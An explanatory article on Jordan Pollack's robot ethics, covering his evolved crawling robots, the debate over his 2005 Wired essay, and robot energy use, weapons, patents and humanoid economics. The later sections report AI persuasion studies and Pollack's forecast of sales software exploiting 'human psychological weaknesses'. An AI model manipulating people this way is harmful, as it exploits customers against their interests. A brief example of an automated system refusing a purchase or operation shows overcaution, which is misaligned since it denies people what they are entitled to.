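# Jordan Pollack on Robot Ethics: "Ethics for the Robot Age" and "Seven Questions for the Age of Robots"

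## Who Jordan Pollack is and what he meant by a robot

Jordan Pollack is a computer scientist at Brandeis University in Waltham, Massachusetts. In his best-known work, from 2000, a computer program designed the shapes and controls of small crawling robots by varying and selecting designs in simulation, and a printer then built some of the best in plastic. In January 2005 he published an essay, "Ethics for the Robot Age", in the technology magazine *Wired*. It belongs to robot ethics, the study of how people should design, sell and use robots. He reportedly also gave a talk, "Seven Questions for the Age of Robots", at a Yale bioethics venue around 2004.

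The text of the *Wired* essay was unavailable, so nothing below relies on it. The essay's questions come from the public discussion of January 2005, so they are other people's reports of Pollack. His own reasoning comes mainly from an interview he gave in 2001 and a short essay he wrote in 2007. No text of the Yale talk was found, nor any record confirming its date or venue.

### A laboratory for artificial evolution

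Pollack finished his doctorate at the University of Illinois in 1987. He taught at Ohio State University for six years, until 1994, and then joined Brandeis University, which now lists him as professor emeritus. His laboratory at Brandeis, the Dynamical and Evolutionary Machine Organization (DEMO), got part of its funding from the US Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He also advised the start-up Abuzz, which the New York Times acquired, and founded an email company, Thinmail. *MIT Technology Review* put him on its "TR10" list in January 2001, and the International Society for Artificial Life gave him its lifetime achievement award in 2017.

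Much of his research concerns neural networks, systems of simple computing units whose behaviour depends on the strength of the connections between them. He combined them with evolutionary computation, in which a program makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions, tests the results and keeps more of the better ones. The Langdon bibliography of genetic programming lists his papers on evolutionary computation from 1992 to 2014. Many deal with co-evolution, where a candidate's success depends on other candidates evolving at the same time, as when game-playing programs improve by playing one another.

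He turned to evolution to produce systems too complex for people to write. In *Software Is a Cultural Solvent*, Pollack (2001) told the website Edge that the largest programs people could write ran to about ten million lines of code. He put the complexity of a brain or an ecosystem at the equivalent of ten billion lines, a thousand times more. He wanted to know "where complexity itself comes from, without a designer". This work produced problem-solvers and games as well as robots, but he remarked that the media liked the robots better.

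### The robots of 2000

Pollack and Hod Lipson, a research scientist at Brandeis, published their experiment in *Nature* on 31 August 2000. *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (Lipson and Pollack, 2000) described a system that evolved a robot's body and controller together and passed the result to an automatic fabricating machine. Until then, researchers in evolutionary robotics, which designs robot bodies and controllers by repeated variation and selection, had mostly worked in purely virtual worlds or evolved only the control programs of robots that people had designed and built. Pollack's own group had evolved static Lego structures, but people had to assemble them by hand.

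The robots were made of bars connected by ball-and-socket joints, together with artificial neurons. When a neuron connected to a bar, the bar became a linear actuator, and the neuron's output set its length. The robots had no sensors, so they could repeat a pattern of movement but could not react to their surroundings.

Evolution began with 200 robots that had no bars or neurons. The program scored each one by the straight-line distance its centre of mass travelled across a simulated infinite floor during 12 cycles of its neural network. It then chose parents in proportion to their scores, so a robot that crawled twice as far was twice as likely to be chosen. Each offspring was a copy of its parent with at least one random change. The probability was 0.1 for a small change to the length of a bar or the strength of a neural connection, 0.03 for splitting a bar or a joint to make room for a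 new bar, 0.03 for attaching a neuron to a bar or detaching it, and 0.01 for adding or removing a loose bar or an unconnected neuron. The program simulated and scored each offspring, then used it to replace a randomly chosen member of the population.

Typically, nothing moved for the first several tens of generations, because a robot needs at least a neural network with a changing output and a connection from that network to a bar, and both had to arise by chance. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulated trials. The simulator treated every instant of motion as a stable resting position, so robots could crawl or walk but not jump. Lipson and Pollack chose this restriction partly because slow, steady movement carries over more reliably from a simulation to a real floor.

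The successful designs typically had around 20 building blocks. Some were symmetrical, although nothing in the code specified or rewarded symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggested that symmetrical bodies tend to move in a straight line and so cover more net distance.

To build a robot, another program turned the evolved points and lines into a solid model with joints and motor housings. A commercial printer then built the whole body in one piece from layers of melted plastic, with the balls already inside their sockets. Printing took between 12 and 22 hours. Lipson and Pollack wrote that the only human work was snapping in the motors and describing to the simulation the "universe" of things that could be made. That is a mostly fair account of the assembly, although the trade magazine Electronic Design reported, in *Computer Program Simulates Evolution In Robotic Population*, that people also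 attached the electronic "brains". But people had also chosen the goal of crawling, written the scoring rule and designed the generic bar, joint and actuator from which the program made its solid models.

By the time of publication, Lipson and Pollack had built three machines. The tetrahedron pushed a central bar against the floor with a hinge-like motion. The arrow ran on a seven-neuron network that moved its central actuator in opposition to two side limbs. The pusher had a raised body and drove an actuator down onto the floor, ratcheting itself forward. Because the printed robots were smaller than their simulated versions, Lipson and Pollack reported the real distances travelled both as measured and adjusted for scale.

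| Machine | Simulated distance (cm) | Real distance, adjusted for scale (cm) | Real distance, as measured (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | 35 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 18 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 15 |

All three moved in the way the simulation predicted, but only the tetrahedron went as far. The arrow managed about 38 per cent of its simulated distance, and the pusher, the best crawler in simulation, about 27 per cent. Lipson and Pollack traced the shortfall to limbs slipping on the surface, which meant that their model of friction was unrealistic. Selection in simulation can favour designs that exploit the simulator's errors, and the program could not detect this because the real robots' performance never fed back into the evolution. Lipson and Pollack wrote that such feedback would eventually be necessary.

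Pollack was more interested in how the robots had come about than in what they did. "It's not what our robots do that is so surprising," he told reporters, according to HPCwire (2000). In the same report, Maja Mataric, who directed the robotics laboratories at the University of Southern California, called the work "an amazing feat" but doubted that the method would extend easily to sensors. She thought nobody had a clear idea of how to evolve a sensor design and then manufacture it.

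### Why this was not self-replication

A program on ordinary computers designed the crawlers, and a commercial plastic printer built them. The crawlers themselves could neither design nor print anything. Even so, The New York Times ran the story on its front page under a headline about a "Robot That Makes Its Own Robots", and NPR's *Robots* (2000) introduced the work as a robot "which constructs other robots".

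Lipson and Pollack had themselves written in *Nature* that their design program, their modelling software and the printer together "form a primitive replicating robot", so reporters did not invent the idea. The description is defensible only if "robot" means the entire installation, and even then the installation did not build a copy of itself. By April 2001 Pollack had dropped the description. When his interviewer at Edge referred to his "self-replicating robots", Pollack answered that the approach was not self-replicating. He explained that software designed a machine for a particular purpose and automatic equipment then built it. He added, "It isn't scary," and presented the approach as a way to make robots cheaply in small numbers.

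Specialists later supported the denial. A self-replicating machine, in the sense used here, makes working copies of itself without human help. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle gave two reasons why the Brandeis work fell short of this. The robots were less capable than the system that produced them, and they needed both a substantial printer and human assembly before they could move. Freitas and Merkle also reported that Lipson and Pollack considered themselves a long way from a printer that could print another printer, and that full self-replication was not a primary goal of the pair's research. Their printer cost about $50,000 and worked only in plastic, so it could not have made its own motors or electronics.

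Lipson later moved to Cornell University, where his group built a robot that did copy itself, a small tower of motorised cubes. In 2005 Peter Weiss reported in *Science News* that the tower could bend over, pick up more cubes and stack them into a second tower of the same shape. It relied on researchers to set the cubes within reach, and each cube already contained a motor, a microprocessor and electromagnets. Gregory Chirikjian of Johns Hopkins University objected that the robot joined complex parts in a trivial way, and said that making something complex out of simple parts would be harder and more impressive. Pollack praised the robot as "a tour de force of elegant engineering". The Brandeis system came closer to what Chirikjian was asking for, since it started from bars and neurons, but it did not copy itself.

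### A computer program attached to hardware

Pollack uses the word "robot" much more broadly than most people do. In 2001 he defined a robot as "a computer program hooked to a real piece of hardware", and added that it must work 24 hours a day and justify the investment in its own creation. His standard examples were the cash machine and the ink-jet printer, which he called "the real robots of today". An ice-cream vending machine at his university also qualified, because it had cost several thousand dollars and was earning enough to justify that cost. Lipson and Pollack had already listed automatic teller machines, in the opening paragraph of the *Nature* paper, among the few kinds of robot that sell in large enough numbers to repay their design costs.

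Six years later, Pollack (2007) loosened the definition in *AI Will Arise*, calling a robot any device "controlled by software" that interacts with the physical world. Earning a consistent return became a separate test for an "economically viable" robot. The new definition includes the three crawlers of 2000, the most famous robots of Pollack's career, which the 2001 definition excluded because they earned nothing, though they still fail the economic test. The *Wired* essay came between the two definitions. Both require that software control the device and that the device act on the physical world, which is enough for reading the debate about the essay.

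Pollack's definition drew on a comparison with the tool industry. He said in 2001 that a workshop has no general-purpose tool, but has drills, lathes and saws, many of them built around an electric motor. He expected hundreds of "dumb, special-purpose machines" to be built around the computer in the same way, for jobs such as cleaning a swimming pool or vacuuming one room. In *Three Generations of Automatically Designed Robots*, Pollack, Lipson and colleagues (2001) likewise proposed evolving special-purpose mechanisms as an alternative to building one general-purpose robot.

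The definition can seem too broad. The 2007 essay also counts the disk drive as a robot, although its moving parts are sealed in a case, and a modern washing machine would qualify too. Robot ethics then begins to overlap with the ethics of automated products in general. Pollack probably would not have minded, since he complained that people were still waiting for the robots of science fiction when real ones, such as the cash machines in bank lobbies, were already in use.

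### Asimov's laws and the cash machine

The best-known rules for robots are the three laws Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 short story. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. And it must protect its own existence as long as doing so doesn't conflict with the first two laws. Engineers have taken the laws seriously. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a two-part article in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, examined their implications for information technology.

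Pollack dismissed Asimov's laws in one sentence. He said in 2001 that cash machines and ink-jet printers are really robots and are already here, and that asking them to obey the laws "does not compute". He did not explain why, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. To follow the first law, a machine must recognise people, know what harms them and foresee the results of both acting and not acting. A cash machine can do none of this. The second law would harm a bank, because a cash machine that obeyed every human order would give money to people without a valid card and code. The third law requires a robot to protect itself, but a cash machine depends on people to protect it, for example by bolting its safe to the floor.

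Asimov's laws require the robot itself to behave well. They are an early fictional version of what philosophers now call machine ethics, the attempt to make machines themselves take moral considerations into account. A cash machine is not an agent that can be given such laws, so the moral decisions belong to people. The bank decides what the machine records about its customers and who bears the loss when it debits an account but delivers no notes. The manufacturer decides how well it resists fraud, and legislators decide whether either of them is held responsible for a failure. These questions arise even without intelligent androids. Pollack himself named one effect of cash machines in 2001, the replacement of bank tellers.

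His argument depends on these machines' limited abilities, and it weakens as they become able to recognise people and predict the consequences of their own actions. Pollack discussed the future of AI in his article *Mindless intelligence* (2006), and in the 2007 essay he was optimistic that machines would one day be "intelligent enough to treat as living creatures". He imagined that such a machine's first job would be selling used cars. He did not believe anyone could program that kind of mind directly, so he expected it to come out of an evolutionary process.

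## The questions he raised, and whether they are ethical questions

The technology news site Slashdot linked to Pollack's essay on 12 January 2005, and readers posted 330 comments. In *Ethical Questions For The Age Of Robots*, balancedi, the user who submitted the link, mentioned four questions: whether robots should eat, whether they should excrete, whether they should be like us, and whether we should be like them. balancedi also asked whether we should care, which may have been a joke rather than one of Pollack's questions. Judging by the comments, the essay also asked whether robots should carry weapons and whether they should receive patents.

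Readers paraphrased the essay, joked about it and argued with one another, so the list is probably incomplete and the wording may not be Pollack's. There is also no evidence that these were among the "seven questions" in the title of the Yale talk.

Many readers were unimpressed. One answered "no" to everything on balancedi's list, and another compared the essay to a ten-year-old's ideas about giant flying robots. A former student of Pollack's defended him, calling his work interesting. Some comments were jokes, but others raised serious objections, most of which denied that Pollack's questions were ethical questions at all.

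### Engineering and manners

One reader asked why these were "issues of ethics, rather than an engineering issue". Another thought the questions about eating and excreting were stupid, because every machine consumes energy and produces waste unless someone invents perpetual motion. The physics is right, but it answers few of the ethical questions. If a household robot runs on a small petrol engine, an engineer can calculate how much fuel it burns and how much carbon monoxide it gives off. The owner can't work out from those figures whether it is acceptable to run the robot under a neighbour's window, or who should pay if the neighbour falls ill.

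According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a problem belongs to AI ethics only if we do not readily know the right thing to do. By this test, deciding how much energy to give robots when people also need it is an ethical problem, but the mere fact that robots need energy is not.

The engineering objection does succeed if "should robots eat?" only means "is food a practical fuel?" Engineers can answer that question, and their answer can differ from machine to machine. One reader asked why there shouldn't be some robots that eat and others that don't. That is a sensible approach to design, but it is less convincing when one owner's choice burdens everyone else.

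Eating and excreting are not only matters of manners, as another reader called them, because a robot's exhaust fumes harm people however polite the robot is. The reader's description would be fair if Pollack had been asking how a robot should behave at the dinner table. Human resemblance is also more than a matter of manners. People readily attribute feelings to machines that act as if they had them, so a human-like design can mislead its users.

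Readers said less about whether we should be like robots. One thought the question was partly about implants, and that each person should decide for themselves. In 2001 Pollack had predicted wearable computers that people would live with all day, so he may have had something similar in mind, but the comments don't show whether he did.

### Robot ethics and machine ethics

Another objection was that a robot is a tool, and that asking whether it should have ethics is like asking whether a hammer should. Someone replied that programmers can make a robot sense its surroundings and make decisions, which a hammer cannot do. The comparison fits some robots better than others. The crawlers of 2000 had no sensors, so in that respect they were close to hammers. A cash machine makes a simple decision when it checks a card and a code before paying out.

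But one reader wrote that the essay was less about robots having ethics than about "how we should apply ethics to creating robots". If so, Pollack could accept the hammer comparison without conceding the objection, since a manufacturer who knowingly sells hammers with loose heads does something wrong even though hammers have no conscience. He had himself likened robots to drills and saws.

The manufacturer's conduct falls under robot ethics, while machine ethics deals with the machine's own decisions. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argued that machine ethics is also needed for complex machines. They left open whether machines can be genuine moral agents. In practice, they aimed to get machines to act as if they were.

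Allen and colleagues agreed that a machine which causes harm in ignorance may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, although its designers might be at fault. But they worried that finding the machine blameless does nothing to protect the people who get hurt. Hundreds of engineers may each work on a part of a complex system, and perhaps none of them can predict how the whole will respond to a new situation. They argued that the machine itself therefore has to recognise possible harm and choose its actions accordingly, and that it isn't enough for engineers to examine their own values.

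In one of their examples, Allen had driven from Texas to California and did not try to use a particular credit card until he was near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious and blocked it, and he had to phone a human agent to remove the flag. Little was at stake, but they asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

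Most of the questions that readers attributed to Pollack belong to robot ethics, because they concern what people should build, sell or permit. The question about patents is a partial exception, since a robot that held a patent would have a legal right of its own. The two fields also overlap, because people decide whether to put a machine in a position where it needs moral judgement. Allen and colleagues wrote that people should intervene more in such machines' decisions if the machines turn out to have clear limits.

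### Energy and waste

One robot's energy use hardly matters, but a large population's could. A reader on Slashdot imagined a billion hungry robots. If each used an average of 100 watts, roughly the rate at which a human body uses energy, then over a year they would consume

10⁹ robots × 100 watts × 8,760 hours = 876 terawatt-hours (TWh).

That is a little under 3 per cent of the world's present electricity demand. If the robots ran on crops instead, they would compete with people for food, and one reader expected rich people to feed their robots before they fed the poor. Another pointed out that battery-powered robots compete for resources too. The choice of energy source still matters, though, because a rooftop solar panel takes much less from a hungry person than a tank of maize fuel does.

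On the question of waste, one reader observed that an electric robot may excrete nothing directly, but the power plant behind it "excretes" a good deal. The reader suggested that the real question was where the excretion should happen, and thought that a large plant pollutes less than many small generators with the same total output. That is a good argument against putting engines in household robots, but relying on a power plant also means that the people who live near it breathe the fumes instead of the robot's owner. Pollack may have been serious about what robots emit, since he had told Edge in 2001 that he considered pollution, disease and war much greater risks than runaway nanomachines.

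So far the growth in energy use has come mainly from data centres, where companies train and run AI models. Data centres are not robots in Pollack's sense, but their energy use is the best available evidence of what happens when automated systems multiply. According to the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA puts their share of world demand at 1.5 per cent in 2025 and about 3 per cent in 2030, when they would use slightly more electricity than Japan does today. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives a newer figure of roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030.

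Data centres' energy use has kept growing despite better engineering. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a single AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Yet data centres' total consumption rose by 17 per cent in 2025, and consumption by AI-focused centres rose by 50 per cent. More people were using AI, and newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

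These figures are not catastrophic. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2 per cent of the electricity sector's total. The harder problem is who bears the costs. Data centres can raise their neighbours' electricity prices where supply is tight, and their discarded equipment is hard to recycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says some companies appear to leave such costs to society at large.

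The number of robots is still far below the imagined billion. Companies installed about 550,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, according to the IEA. Some multi-purpose robots run for only one or two hours on a charge, and the agency estimates that batteries would need to store about twice as much energy for their weight for such a robot to work a human shift. At the current rate of improvement, this would take around ten years.

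### Weapons

One reader denied that the essay's questions were ethical, and claimed that even a robot carrying a weapon raises no ethical question. This is hard to defend. A weapon is a tool, but few people think it makes no moral difference who builds it, who buys it or what they do with it.

In its discussion of drone warfare, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a side that can kill with impunity has few reasons not to. This argument doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent, so it also applies to teleoperated machines, which a person controls from a distance and which are robots in Pollack's broad sense.

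Opponents of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making each decision, argue that these weapons make extrajudicial killing easier, take responsibility away from people and make wars more likely. Defenders reply that robots might commit fewer war crimes than human soldiers. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians and to use only necessary and proportionate force. It is easy to tell a warship from a civilian ship but much harder to tell a fighter from a farmer, which favours different rules for different targets over a single answer to whether robots should carry weapons.

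The technology has moved faster than its critics expected. In 1983 DARPA proposed completely autonomous vehicles for reconnaissance and attack, and three years later critics dismissed the idea as fantasy. The encyclopedia's entry treats it as a reality for easily identified targets such as missiles, ships and tanks, though not for human combatants. More recently, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quoted Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, as saying that armed forces were already deploying autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield, including AI in target selection. This is a campaigner's statement, and it gives no count of particular attacks.

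No treaty yet deals specifically with these weapons. The obvious place for one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts particular kinds of arms. Halfway through the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status Løvold describes as unsettled. ABC News also found no firm commitment in the result (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The convention's 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

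### Patents

Pollack's remarks of 2001 suggest asking who, if anyone, should own an invention produced by a computer program. This is a better question than whether robots should be given patents, an idea that one reader found absurd and that makes little sense for a cash machine.

Pollack told Edge that his laboratory's software had made inventions that "in another age, could be patented". His examples were a triangle, a ratchet (seen earlier in the pusher) and a breast stroke. People had long known about all three, so the software had rediscovered them, and nobody could have patented them in 2000. But a program that can find a ratchet without being told about ratchets might also find something new.

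Pollack connected this to a wider change in the law. Copyright traditionally protected texts, and patents protected inventions. Software is a text that operates as a machine when a computer runs it. A few lines of code can describe a wheel, and an automatic factory can then make the wheel from that description. The US patent office had once rejected algorithms as part of nature, but by 2001 it was granting patents on software and even on business ideas. Pollack wanted his own university to give up its patent policy and take a 9 per cent share in the intellectual property it had helped to develop.

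Patents raise an ethical question here because the public accepts a temporary monopoly in exchange for inventions that people might otherwise not have made or disclosed. Pollack's method was meant to remove expensive human engineers from the design of robots. If it makes inventing cheap, the public has less reason to grant monopolies, and a company with enough computers could claim many designs before anyone else had thought of them. But developing the software and testing its designs still costs money, so some case for patents remains.

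Courts have since answered the literal question much as the sceptical reader did. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US federal appeals court held that an inventor must be a human being, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that classes AI systems as tools that human inventors use. A person who uses one can still get a patent if a human being conceived the invention.

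The Brandeis crawlers are an awkward case for that condition. Neither Lipson nor Pollack had pictured the arrow or the pusher before the program produced it. If choosing the goal and the parts doesn't count as conceiving the machine, the machine has no inventor and anyone may copy it. A company in that position would have a good reason to exaggerate its engineers' contribution.

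## Humanoid robots, cost and human work

Pollack's case against humanoid robots in 2001 was mainly economic. He asked Edge's readers to imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that cost $5 million to develop and $5,000 to buy. Anyone could instead buy an ordinary vacuum for $100 and push it themselves, or pay someone else $8 an hour to do it. He saw "a huge chasm to cross" before anybody could build a general-purpose humanoid cheap enough to hire in place of a person.

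### The price of a robot

At $8 an hour, the robot's $5,000 price would pay a cleaner for 625 hours, or about 12 years of vacuuming for one hour a week. The cleaner could also vacuum the stairs. Subtracting $100 for an ordinary vacuum reduces the total by 12.5 hours.

The $5 million matters because the manufacturer has to recover it from sales. To break even, it must charge

price = development cost ÷ number sold + cost of making one robot.

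A company that spends $5 million developing a robot has to recover $5,000 per robot for development alone if it sells 1,000, but only $5 if it sells a million. Robots therefore stay expensive while few people buy them, and the high price discourages people from buying more.

Pollack's other example contains a mistake. He imagined ten engineers, each earning $100,000 a year, who spend five years designing a robot horse or tank. Only ten customers want one, and he said that each machine would have to sell for $10 million to cover the design. The correct figure is much lower:

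10 engineers × $100,000 × 5 years = $5 million

$5 million ÷ 10 machines = $500,000 each.

Pollack overstated the price twentyfold, but his argument still holds for any robot that competes with low-paid workers. Excluding materials, the robot would cost $500,000, enough to buy 62,500 hours of work at $8 an hour, or about 30 years of full-time employment. The argument is weaker for rich customers. Armies pay far more than $500,000 for an ordinary tank, so they might well buy a robot tank at that price. Pollack said that the robotics industry of 2001 sold expensive machines to industries profitable enough to afford them.

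A factory might need only three or five copies of a robot, or might use one for a six-month production run, which is too short to repay a large investment in design. Pollack's remedy was to have software design the machine, as it had designed the crawlers of 2000. Without engineers' salaries, the price could fall towards the cost of the materials. He thought this approach could have some impact by 2010 by producing cheap "dumbots" for assembly, cleaning, entertainment and military work. He said a general-purpose humanoid would not arrive "for centuries".

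A humanoid that could work in kitchens, warehouses and shops would cost far more to develop than a special-purpose machine, but its maker could also sell far more copies of one design. The break-even formula alone therefore does not favour special-purpose machines. Pollack's preference for simple machines also depended on his belief that the software for such a humanoid was out of reach.

Robot vacuums soon reached the mass market. In 2002 the American company iRobot began selling the Roomba for about $200, or 25 hours of labour at the wage Pollack used. It was the kind of simple, single-task machine he had predicted, but human engineers designed it, and mass-market sales paid for their work.

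### Salespeople and puppets

In his 2007 essay, Pollack described one way humanoids could become affordable sooner. Animated characters already greeted customers on websites. Companies would program them to exploit "human psychological weaknesses", and the revenue from a character that sold life insurance or securities well would fund its improvement. Meanwhile, toy makers would keep selling mechanical puppets, such as the talking chimp and Elvis heads of the time, until one became popular enough for mass production to make human-like bodies cheap. Robots that combined the best sales software with these bodies could begin to replace salespeople in car showrooms and furniture stores.

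He added that these machines would be "empty puppets unless inhabited by low wage workers over broadband". A remote worker would supply the understanding that the software lacked. Pollack expected machines with minds of their own to take over the puppets eventually, but gave no date.

This forecast is mostly consistent with the one from 2001, because a robot can have a human-like body without having general ability. A robot that only sells cars is a special-purpose machine, whatever it looks like. The economics are also the same, since mass sales of toys would spread the cost of designing the body. But the remote worker creates a difficulty for the earlier forecast. If the puppet has good enough hands, the person who sells sofas through it can also use it to sweep the shop. The worker and the machine together would then be a general-purpose humanoid, without a wait of centuries for the software.

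### What humanoids cost in 2026

Companies now sell humanoids, and Pollack's method can be applied to their prices. NEO, a household robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). The Chinese carmaker XPeng plans to charge more than 300,000 yuan, about $44,740, for its robot IRON (Modern Robotics, 2026, *XPeng's IRON humanoid gets a job as a store assistant*). Digit, a warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, costs about $200,000, according to the company's stock-market filing (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Adjusted for inflation, $8 in 2001 is roughly $15 today.

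| Robot | Purchase price | Hours of labour at $15 | Years of full-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | $20,000 | 1,333 | 0.6 |
| IRON | at least $44,740 | 2,983 | 1.4 |
| Digit | $200,000 | 13,333 | 6.4 |

By this measure NEO looks like a bargain, but only if it can do a person's work without a human operator. In October 2026 the Russian magazine Компьютерра reported, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, that an operator in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it. Somebody has to pay the operator, and the owner has to accept a stranger looking around the house.

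Digit's purchase price excludes a $20,000 deployment fee and about $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Customers can instead rent one for about $8,500 a month, after a $25,000 deployment fee. If a rented Digit works as fast as a person, it has to run almost 19 hours a day to be cheaper than a $15-an-hour worker, not counting the deployment fee. If the worker costs the employer $25 an hour, Digit has to run about 11 hours a day. A warehouse with two shifts could manage that, though robots also have to stop and charge.

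Development costs remain the larger problem. Agility had $1.8 million in sales in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. It hopes to deploy about 800 of its newest robots in 2027, and each would have to bring in an extra $175,000 just to repay the 2025 loss. The company says its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) found only one deployment that a customer had confirmed.

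Sales are growing quickly elsewhere, mostly in China. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year so far, according to the industry site HumanoidMegaHub. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives a separate estimate of 16,500 for the third quarter, up 347 per cent on a year earlier. Shipments are a poor measure of useful work, however, and Counterpoint attributed most of the growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were working, and that customers had bought most of the others for entertainment. This is one businessman's estimate, but it fits Pollack's expectation that entertainment would pay for the robots' bodies.

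Some humanoids do factory work nearly as well as people. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reported that Xiaomi's robots succeeded 98 per cent of the time at a station for fitting self-tapping nuts, one percentage point below human workers, and 90 per cent of the time at sorting console covers and folding bins. These are the company's figures for a few fixed tasks, but they come only 25 years after Pollack's interview, and the same body already does more than one job. Pollack was right that simple machines would come first, but his estimate of "centuries" now looks far too long.

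### A robot in the car showroom

Pollack's guess about car showrooms was unusually specific, and XPeng is now trying the idea with its humanoid robot, IRON. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *小鹏机器人IRON化身销售员 广州车展促成小鹏P7订单* (2026) that IRON helped to sell a car at the Guangzhou motor show on 27 November 2026. The robot described the car's design and performance, and when a customer asked for a compliment, it praised the customer's good eye and foresight. Xinhua's *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON takes the stage* (2026) reported that XPeng will try IRON as a sales assistant in its own shops in early 2027.

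One sale is very little evidence. Human staff worked alongside the robot, and the buyer had already intended to buy a car but said IRON sped up the decision. The novelty of meeting a humanoid at a motor show may also wear off once every dealer has one.

There is much better evidence that software can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the other experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the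 canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than that same neutral group.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters typed 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a claim was false.

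A humanoid selling in a showroom would lose much of the speed that made the AI persuasive in text, because reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues also warned that experienced salespeople might do better than the people they tested. Most of the AI's effect on opinions had disappeared when they surveyed participants again five to ten months later, but this matters less for selling because the customer needs to stay convinced only until the contract is signed.

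Software can also sell without a body. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), tested AI persuasion in online shopping, but only for eBooks and in a single session, so its results may not carry over to something as expensive as a car. In 2005, a reader commenting on balancedi's Slashdot post made a similar point about call centres. According to this reader, Pollack's *Wired* essay discussed using robots there, which the reader thought absurd because an intelligent telephone system could do the job without a humanoid. The reader was right about telephone work, because a body helps only where the customer wants to meet someone or the job involves moving things.

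### Workers on the other end of the line

Low-wage workers already operate robots over broadband, as Pollack imagined, but the robots stock shelves instead of selling cars. The Japanese company Telexistence has put robots in the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores in Tokyo, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. Employees of another company, Astro Robotics, monitor them from Manila. When a robot drops a can, an operator may put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to help it recover. About 60 people do this work, and they have to step in about 4 per cent of the time, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, which summarises a report by the news site Rest of World. Pollack had imagined a worker controlling the robot like a puppet, whereas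 these robots mostly run themselves.

The Manila operators earn between $250 and $315 a month. SoraNews24's *Convenience store robot pilots wanted wages start at 1450 yen per hour* (2022) reported on an advertisement for people to control such robots, with pay starting at 1,450 yen an hour. At that wage, a 160-hour month would have paid 232,000 yen, then about $1,800, or roughly six times what the operators in Manila earn.

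Teleoperation therefore lets an employer use foreign workers who never enter the country. Japan is short of workers but cautious about immigration. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) presented the arrangement as a benefit to Filipinos, who no longer need to move to Japan. It does benefit people who would rather stay with their families. But a worker who moves to Tokyo can earn Tokyo wages, change employers there and perhaps settle, while an operator in Manila can do none of these.

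Operators' wages are too small a part of the cost of running a shop to decide whether the robots are worthwhile, though defenders can reply that the business needs low wages to make sense. Sixty operators on $315 a month cost $18,900 a month, or about $63 for each of 300 stores. Doubling their pay would cost each store about $2 more a day. These figures leave out Astro Robotics' other expenses.

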